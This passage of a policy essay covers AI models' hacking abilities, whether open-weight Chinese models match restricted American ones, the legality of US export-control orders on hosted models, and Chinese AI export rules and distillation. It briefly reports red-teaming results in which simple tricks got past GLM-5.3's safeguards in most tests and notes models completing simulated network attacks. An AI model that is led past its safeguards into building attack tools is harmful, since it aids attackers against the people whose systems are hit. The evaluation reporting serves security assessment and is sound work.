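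It is unclear whether open models are further behind closed ones in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. But on a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had earlier put the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

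### Mythos and its first closed rival

OpenAI needed much less time to get close to Mythos Preview. In early May, a month after Anthropic announced that model, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed it. Ten runs per model are too few to distinguish the two results.

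The match was probably less close than it looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put that version about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

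Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development. Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos was also better at finding flaws. Partners found many more flaws after April, but Anthropic had given them up to $100 million in credits to look, and older models might have found the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already searched curl with other AI tools.

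This difference strengthens the case for restriction. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender mostly needs to know where the flaw is, and cheaper models can often find it. Holding back a model that is unusually good at writing exploits should therefore hurt attackers more than defenders. It hurts defenders too, because such a model can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos's main advantages for defenders were probably fewer false alarms and more accurate severity ratings, both of which save people time.

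### How open-weight models caught up

In July the best American models could still do things that the newest Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, could not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run commands of their choosing, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In the simulated network attack, which had 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts.

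Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap by September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and looks better by comparison, but outside testers were also impressed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders.

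Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open models nearly match closed ones in hacking knowledge, but that they are less reliable over a long attack and recover less well from setbacks.

By December, an open-weight model had matched one of the two models in the June order on some tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with better defences than the old one:

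| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with standard protections, attacker already inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker outside without a password | 1 of 10 | None, but one attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | None of 12 | None of 12 |

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 148 days later. Officials had feared that foreigners would use Mythos 5, but once Kimi's weights were public, any foreigner with enough computing power could run a comparable model. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, whereas Kimi refused nothing even without a jailbreak. An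 attacker choosing between Kimi and the public version of Claude would probably do better with Kimi.

The match may not extend to every kind of hacking. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, notes that AISI did not test exploit development, where Mythos stood out most and where Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July. The test networks had no human defenders, and AISI had planted a route into the first two. With so few attempts, the tests could also have missed a modest difference between the models.

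OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the third network, which has no known way in. AISI has not reported an open-weight model that can do this, so a few closed models have an ability that attackers cannot download. According to Martin, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

### An attempt to hold back an open model's hacking

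Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The reduced score was still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But even without that material, the new model scored 48 points higher than the old one. Most of the improvement probably came from better general programming and more practice at long tasks, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If Moonshot filtered only the new training data, the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks.

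This makes it harder to restrict hacking ability separately from the rest of a model. It also suggests that open-weight developers will keep producing models that are capable of hacking, even if they try not to, as long as they are competing to build models that write better software.

### What defenders do with a head start

A lag of several months gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, though they have been much better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had similar models.

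Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found, and few of them are marked as fixed. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be somewhat higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it yet.

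The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. Suppose they start with those 4,866 flaws and repair either one or fifty a day. One a day is roughly the rate in the ledger if the 217 fixes date from April onwards. Fifty a day is an optimistic guess at what a well-funded effort might manage.

| Head start | Fixed at 1 a day | Fixed at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the longest early access under Order 14409 | 30 (0.6 per cent) | 1,500 (31 per cent) |
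| 120 days, a short lag | 120 (2.5 per cent) | All, after 98 days |
| 210 days, a long lag | 210 (4.3 per cent) | All, after 98 days |

At the slow speed, clearing the list would take more than thirteen years, so neither a 30-day delay nor the whole lag would make much difference. At the fast speed, 30 days would clear much of the list and four months would clear all of it. Funding maintainers could therefore improve security more than a longer delay would.

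The lag also limits how much a delay can help. If an open-weight model of the same strength appears after 10 days, the other 20 days of a 30-day delay only keep customers from using the restricted model. The time also helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. If officials didn't share the flaws they found during 30 days of early access, defenders with a 120-day lag would have 90 days left. At fifty repairs a day, they would fix 4,500 flaws and leave 366 open.

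### Whether the serious flaws come first

Supporters of restriction can reply that a raw count is misleading, because maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first and attackers never use most of the others. The second claim is well supported, since VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

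If that share applied to the 4,866 unfixed flaws, attackers would eventually use about 68 of them. At one fix a day, maintainers who knew which ones these were could fix 30 in a month and all 68 well within a four-month lag. If they picked flaws at random, they would probably fix none of the 68 in a month. Even this slow pace could therefore be enough if maintainers choose well, and Mythos's better judgement of severity is useful for that. VulnCheck's totals don't show whether the 217 fixed flaws were the dangerous ones.

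The 1.4 per cent is an imperfect guide to the risk. The share stayed about the same while the number of recorded flaws more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. The share also reflects a time when few people had the skill to write an exploit. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, so attackers may soon find it worthwhile to use flaws they would once have ignored.

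In the same experiment, GLM-5.3 started from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Such fixes show attackers where the flaws are while users are still exposed. Epoch AI got attacks that worked against six Firefox releases and needed only one click from the victim. Publishing thousands of fixes quickly could therefore leave users less safe for a while if the updates are slow to follow.

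Large companies seem to be doing better than the ledger suggests. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded a number of serious flaws in May that was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. Companies often announce a flaw in their own product only when a patch is ready, so many of these were probably fixed. A head start probably helps companies like these most, because they have paid security teams, and helps volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time least.

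### What evidence would settle the matter

Restriction would be vindicated if defenders had fixed the flaws that mattered before attackers started using a newly available ability. Researchers could look for this now by checking which of the flaws that Project Glasswing found before September, when GLM-5.3 was available, attackers have used since. The head start worked if attackers mostly failed against organisations with early access and succeeded against similar ones without it.

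Restriction would be much harder to justify if both groups suffered equally, or if open-weight models regularly came out before defenders had fixed the most dangerous flaws. In either case, the public would have gone without a useful model for little benefit. A government might still want a few months' lead for its own hackers, but that is a different aim from protecting hospitals and banks.

The June order does poorly by this standard. It lasted eighteen days, about an eighth of the time before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders. Nobody has pointed to a flaw that was fixed because of it. GPT-6 Astra is a better test because OpenAI released it in stages. If an open-weight model can break into AISI's third network in 2027, the break-ins that follow will show how well the organisations with early access used their time.

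## Whether the law lets a government withdraw a hosted model

In June the Commerce Department relied on export-control law to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress and officials wrote that law mainly for things that move, such as machines, chips, blueprints and copies of software. The two models stayed on computers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, so the dispute is about whether letting a foreigner use such a model counts as exporting it.

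### The statute, the regulations and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as the process for making a chip.

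The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending or taking an item out of the United States. The definition also includes releasing technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, while object code is the form that a computer runs.

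Officials usually create a licence requirement by publishing a rule, but they can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, and officials do not have to publish it or ask for comments. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Lutnick used one to impose a licence requirement that covered all foreign nationals.

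Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That could justify blocking a Chinese intelligence officer, but it is a weak basis for blocking Anthropic's Canadian staff. Officials could answer that nobody can tell who is using an account, but the regulation names particular countries, and the letter did not explain which intelligence uses Lutnick feared.

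The other provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, suits the order better. It allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and expressly mentions informing a person that they need a licence. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments, and Kessler told Congress that no other department had formally reviewed the June order. The government could reply that it listed artificial intelligence as a candidate in 2018, but including such a broad category on a candidate list is not a finding about these models.

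### Why a court might not correct a mistake

Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for suing federal agencies, so a judge could not strike down the June letter merely for giving no reasons. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce lacked the power to issue the letter, but that argument is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that this kind of claim succeeds only if the agency defied a specific prohibition in a statute, and called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass". No provision of the 2018 act specifically forbids officials from treating use of a hosted model as an export, so Anthropic could lose even if its reading of "export" is correct.

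A company could probably get a fuller hearing by ignoring the order and then contesting the penalties, but few executives would do this when the penalties include prison.

### A French engineer in San Francisco

Suppose a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to find a bug in her employer's payroll program. If she had a green card, she would count as an American for these purposes.

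1. Her request travels to a data centre in Oregon. Nothing has left the United States, so only the deemed-export rule can apply.
2. Computers there run the request through the model. The weights and the model's source code stay where they are.
3. She receives an explanation of the bug and six corrected lines of code.
4. A lawyer now asks whether anyone released controlled technology or source code to her. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, that happens when she inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

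She has seen source code, but it belongs to a payroll program that needs no licence, and she has learned nothing about how Fable works inside. On an ordinary reading, she received only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model. The essay also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

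The result changes with what she receives:

| Case | What she receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| She asks about the payroll program in San Francisco | An ordinary answer | Probably not |
| She asks the same question from Paris | An ordinary answer that crosses the border, without the model | Probably not an export of the model |
| She asks for attack code of a kind the regulations control | An answer that may itself be controlled | Possibly, for that answer |
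| She works at Anthropic and can open the weights | The model itself | Probably, if the weights are controlled |

The request for attack code is the government's best starting point. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order's legal framework "facially plausible" partly because information needed to develop or use cyberattack tools can count as technology. A model's answer could contain such information. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreigners. The legal question then depends on how much Amazon's bypass unlocked, which the two sides disputed in June.

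Lutnick's letter did not make that argument. It required a licence for the two models and said nothing about particular kinds of answer.

Officials could also point to distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay responds by citing the exemption for object code. Giving a foreigner object code inside the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, although copying a frontier model may be worth far more than reconstructing an ordinary program. In any case, a rule aimed at distillation would restrict accounts that send millions of requests and would not affect users like the engineer with the payroll bug.

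A control on the weights would apply most clearly to Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that it might shut out some of the staff needed to repair the safeguards.

### Seventeen years of advice about cloud services

The department had told companies for years that cloud services mostly fall outside these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the regulations do not cover renting out computing power. The reason, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014), is that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. In 2011 the bureau added that a cloud company does not make a deemed export of its customers' data when a foreign employee maintains its servers.

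The opinion most relevant to hosted models came later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered a question about online stores whose customers use a program and all its features without downloading it. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, the bureau confirmed that the earlier reasoning applied. A frontier model does differ from ordinary software, because it supplies expertise instead of processing what the customer already knows, and the government could try to distinguish it on that ground. But this difference concerns the model's answers, and the model itself still stays with its provider.

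When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export or deemed reexport" of the models (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Each term makes sense for a copy of the weights, but none plainly describes a hosted model answering the French engineer's question. Anthropic would export the weights by sending them to London. A customer there would reexport them by sending them on to Tokyo, or transfer them in-country by giving them to another London company. Showing the weights to the engineer would be a deemed export in San Francisco and a deemed reexport in London.

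The department evidently considered using a hosted model to be an export. On 26 June it had exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Employees who only used the hosted model would not have needed an exemption if that use were not an export. Lutnick also stood by the claim that Anthropic had needed a licence, writing that it "no longer" needed one.

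That claim creates another difficulty for the government, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already made widely available to the public. There was an export only if using Fable amounts to receiving it, and in that case Anthropic had arguably released Fable to the public on 9 June, three days before the order. Officials could answer that paying customers never got a copy they could pass on, but that would make it harder to argue that those customers received the model at all. The exemption would not cover Mythos 5, which was never public.

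In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that current law does not cover remote access. The bill is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that officials already have.

The bureau's next step also suggests caution. In November it published a rule on foreign companies that rent advanced chips over the internet, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule required a licence to ship chips to data centres that would provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, but it did not declare remote use an export. Officials cannot use that licence requirement against Fable running in Oregon, because no chip leaves the country.

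### The rule on model weights

For a time the regulations did cover models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, added a control on the weights of some closed models. According to a summary on JD Supra, it applied to those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in Reason magazine's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* that no model then in existence reached that threshold.

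The rule did not cover open-weight models. It treated some cloud services as a warning sign, but only because a foreign company might rent computers to train its own model and obtain controlled weights. Customers who only asked a hosted model questions received no weights and needed no licence.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, but the formal repeal took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows that the classification for weights remained until the November chip rule. The control was therefore still law on 12 June, although Lutnick did not cite it. It would have supported restricting access for Anthropic's foreign researchers, but not for its customers.

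A new published rule could fix some of the June letter's defects. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category, 0Y521, in which the bureau could state the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer could then tell whether its models were covered. But the category would still control exports, so officials would still need to show that using a hosted model counts as an export.

### Code, weights and answers as speech

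American judges last dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program Snuffle without a government licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that source code is speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it.

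The law professor Peter Junger brought a similar case over code he wanted to put on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court in Cincinnati agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, and added that judges must consider what the code does. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful, so neither case established a right to export software.

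Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. That seems right under the encryption cases, since people can read and discuss an algorithm but don't use billions of numerical weights to explain ideas to each other. They also expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create with a language model, because they regard the user as the speaker.

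Users therefore have the best free-speech claim. A lawyer who drafts a brief with Fable is producing speech, and the June order took away the tool. The French engineer could make this claim too, because the Supreme Court has long held that foreigners living in the United States have free-speech rights. Her cousin in Paris probably could not, because the court said in 2020 that foreigners abroad do not have those rights.

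The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, but the law targeted foreign control rather than any particular message, and the justices gave weight to the government's judgement about national security. Lutnick likewise objected to hacking rather than to opinions, and Anthropic's older models remained available to anyone who wanted to write. But Congress had passed the TikTok law after long study, while Lutnick acted within a day and gave no explanation. He also stopped people from using Fable for work unrelated to the danger, such as letters and legal briefs.

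Anthropic could also have argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher explain that courts almost never let officials forbid a particular publication unless it threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Courts are more willing to accept a general approval scheme with proper safeguards, and Mark and Scher think limits on access to a model would be treated as this kind of scheme.

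The usual model for those safeguards is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It requires officials to decide quickly, go promptly to court if they refuse permission, and prove their case there. The June order would probably fail that test, if it applied, because the order had no end date or stated criteria and Congress had ruled out most court review. The government would argue that the test doesn't apply because export officials, unlike film censors, judge a product's recipients and capabilities rather than its content. The *Bernstein* panel rejected a similar argument, but its opinion no longer has legal force.

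A retaliation claim, like the one Anthropic made in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, would not depend on any of these definitions, but Anthropic would need evidence of motive. Rozenshtein quotes Hegseth celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company "forever". That shows hostility, but Hegseth did not sign the order, and Lutnick can point to the NSA's warning as an innocent explanation.

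### Whether Congress has to speak clearly

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore expect an approval system for AI models to need new legislation. The doctrine also seems likely to apply to a power to switch off hosted models, because if answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, the department might by the same reasoning be able to require licences for much of the software that American companies provide over the internet.

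Officials can reply that a single eighteen-day order against one company is not a licensing system. They can also argue that Congress deliberately gives the executive wide powers over national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took that view in 2025, writing that the doctrine does not ordinarily apply to national security.

This is a serious answer, but the court has since held that Trump's tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act were illegal, as the law firm Lieff Cabraser recounts in *International Trade Illegal Tariffs Class Action Litigation*. The ruling shows that a security statute does not give the president every power he claims under it. Tariffs affect far more of the economy than two AI models do, so the ruling is not a direct precedent, but it gives the government reason for caution.

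### Other powers officials might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Act also covers services, so it avoids the question about exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to the Harvard essay. The Commerce bureau warned in its 2009 opinion that the Treasury might restrict cloud computing where Commerce did not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

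However, the act forbids the president to regulate "informational materials", which include publications, films and artworks. In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In a Maine case about sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the U.S. government's own *Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cited the exception to argue that the sanctions might not restrict the plaintiffs' work at all.

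A customer could argue that Fable's answers are informational materials, as the legal AI start-up Legion did in its June lawsuit. But the Treasury's rules protect only material that already exists, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. This is probably the government's best argument that the exception doesn't apply, though no court seems to have applied that limit to AI.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use in February, is better suited to obtaining a model than to withdrawing one. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes powers to put defence contracts first, allocate resources and demand information. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. A president might use it to reserve computing capacity for the military, which would leave less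 for other customers.

Critics of Biden's reporting rule said the Defense Production Act concerns production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this objection legally dubious, since reports can help officials plan production. The objection would be much stronger against an order barring a company from serving foreigners. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

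### No ruling yet

No court has ruled on the June order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its customer Legion sued but dropped the case after Anthropic restored its access. Legion had argued that the government exceeded the export-control act, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that the dispute "was never just about Legion".

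Lutnick could issue another order and withdraw it before a judge decides. Courts can still rule on disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for review, so a customer could ask for a ruling even after regaining access, though it would have to keep paying lawyers to settle a point of principle. Anthropic has the most at stake, but also the most reason to stay on good terms with the department.

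An appeals court or the Supreme Court would have to settle whether a provider releases technology when a foreigner uses a hosted model. The wording of the law favours the view that it does not. If a court agreed with that view, the department could still control copies of the weights and perhaps dangerous answers, but it would need a new law to forbid foreigners to use a model. If a court ruled that such use is a release, officials could require a licence for any hosted model they considered dangerous enough, though the constitutional claims could still limit that power.

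A judge could easily avoid deciding what "export" means. The narrowest ruling against the government would be that the rule on military intelligence does not justify a worldwide ban, and Lutnick could respond with a new letter citing only section 4817. A ruling that Anthropic had not met the Supreme Court's "Hail Mary" standard would also leave the question open. Congress could settle it sooner by passing the Remote Access Security Act with wording that clearly covers AI models, though users could still bring their free-speech claims.

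## Whether restrictions preserve a lead or drive users to Chinese models

Even if American law lets officials block foreigners from using a model, those foreigners can turn to Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions think they keep the United States ahead of China, while critics think they drive customers to Chinese models. Both claims depend partly on Chinese policy, because a Chinese model can replace an American one abroad only if the Chinese government allows people outside China to use it.

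### China's controls on its own models

Chinese developers already had to register public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch, as Loesel described. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, from Geopolitechs, says that Chinese regulation has focused on these filings, the content models produce and the data they use. These rules mostly concern the output people in China see rather than who uses the models abroad.

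In 2026 the government also tried to keep AI companies, staff and technology from leaving the country:

- In April, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.
- In May, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek began to need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).
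- In early June, new rules tightened control over foreign deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.
- In June and early July, the Commerce Ministry discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.
- On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

The first three steps came before the order against Anthropic, so they weren't a response to it, but the talks may have been. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the idea of export controls as mirroring the American order. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cites two sources who say Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos against China. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence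 and limiting who may fund AI start-ups.

The October draft is milder than those talks suggested. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on key sensitive state data, and behind agents that serve defence, critical information systems or core government work. Exporting other listed technologies would require a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing.

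The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (China Daily, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the revision was routine and "does not target any specific country, region or entity". The ministry's security argument resembles Lutnick's, but the two governments chose opposite things to restrict. Lutnick required a licence for foreigners to use two hosted models, and Washington's August framework did not restrict open models. Beijing would not restrict hosted use but would require a licence to transfer the model itself. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, since nobody can recall published weights.

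It is unclear how strictly Beijing will apply the draft rules. Companies have had to register some technology transfers since 16 October, though the rules are not yet final. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some British hacking tests. That model was an obvious one to hold back if Beijing meant to keep strong hacking tools from spreading.

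### Why some Chinese models are open and others are not

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Open weights probably also help with China's shortage of advanced chips, because foreign companies can run a Chinese model on their own computers.

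Alibaba nevertheless kept the weights of its flagship Qwen4-Max private when it launched in mid-November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can give away smaller models to attract developers and charge for its best one. Moonshot has no comparable one and gains more from having other companies host Kimi.

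Commercial reasons are enough to explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, since it had kept earlier Max models closed too. Officials may also have preferred this, since Alibaba took part in the summer talks. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keeping them in China. If Beijing adopted that idea, foreign users could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but might not get better ones.

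### Distillation as a way round restricted access

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a developer learn from a restricted model without having its weights. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models.

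That case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. An earlier Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had also used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, but both companies' terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

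On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work, and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

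The advisory gives little public evidence, and one of its details looks wrong. It says DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so it could have used them later.

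The next day China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), said the accusation had no factual or legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The charge of double standards is only partly fair, because a company that publishes its weights for others to build on has usually agreed to this kind of use, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

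The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each view suits those who hold it, since the first makes American limits on chip sales look less like a failure and the second gives Chinese engineers more of the credit.

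Kimi's record suggests that copying cannot be the whole explanation. Customers could use Fable 5 for less than four days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve Kimi K3 late in its training, but could hardly have built the model on them. Fable's safeguards would also have made its hacking skill much harder to copy than its programming skill. But much of Kimi's hacking ability probably comes from its programming ability, so distillation may still have played an important role.

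If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, the public release of Fable gave a Chinese competitor useful material within weeks. That is a good reason to vet customers of the strongest models, but a weaker reason for an order against all foreign nationals, because Anthropic already barred users in China and the agencies say Chinese companies evaded such bans.

### The claim that restrictions help Chinese suppliers

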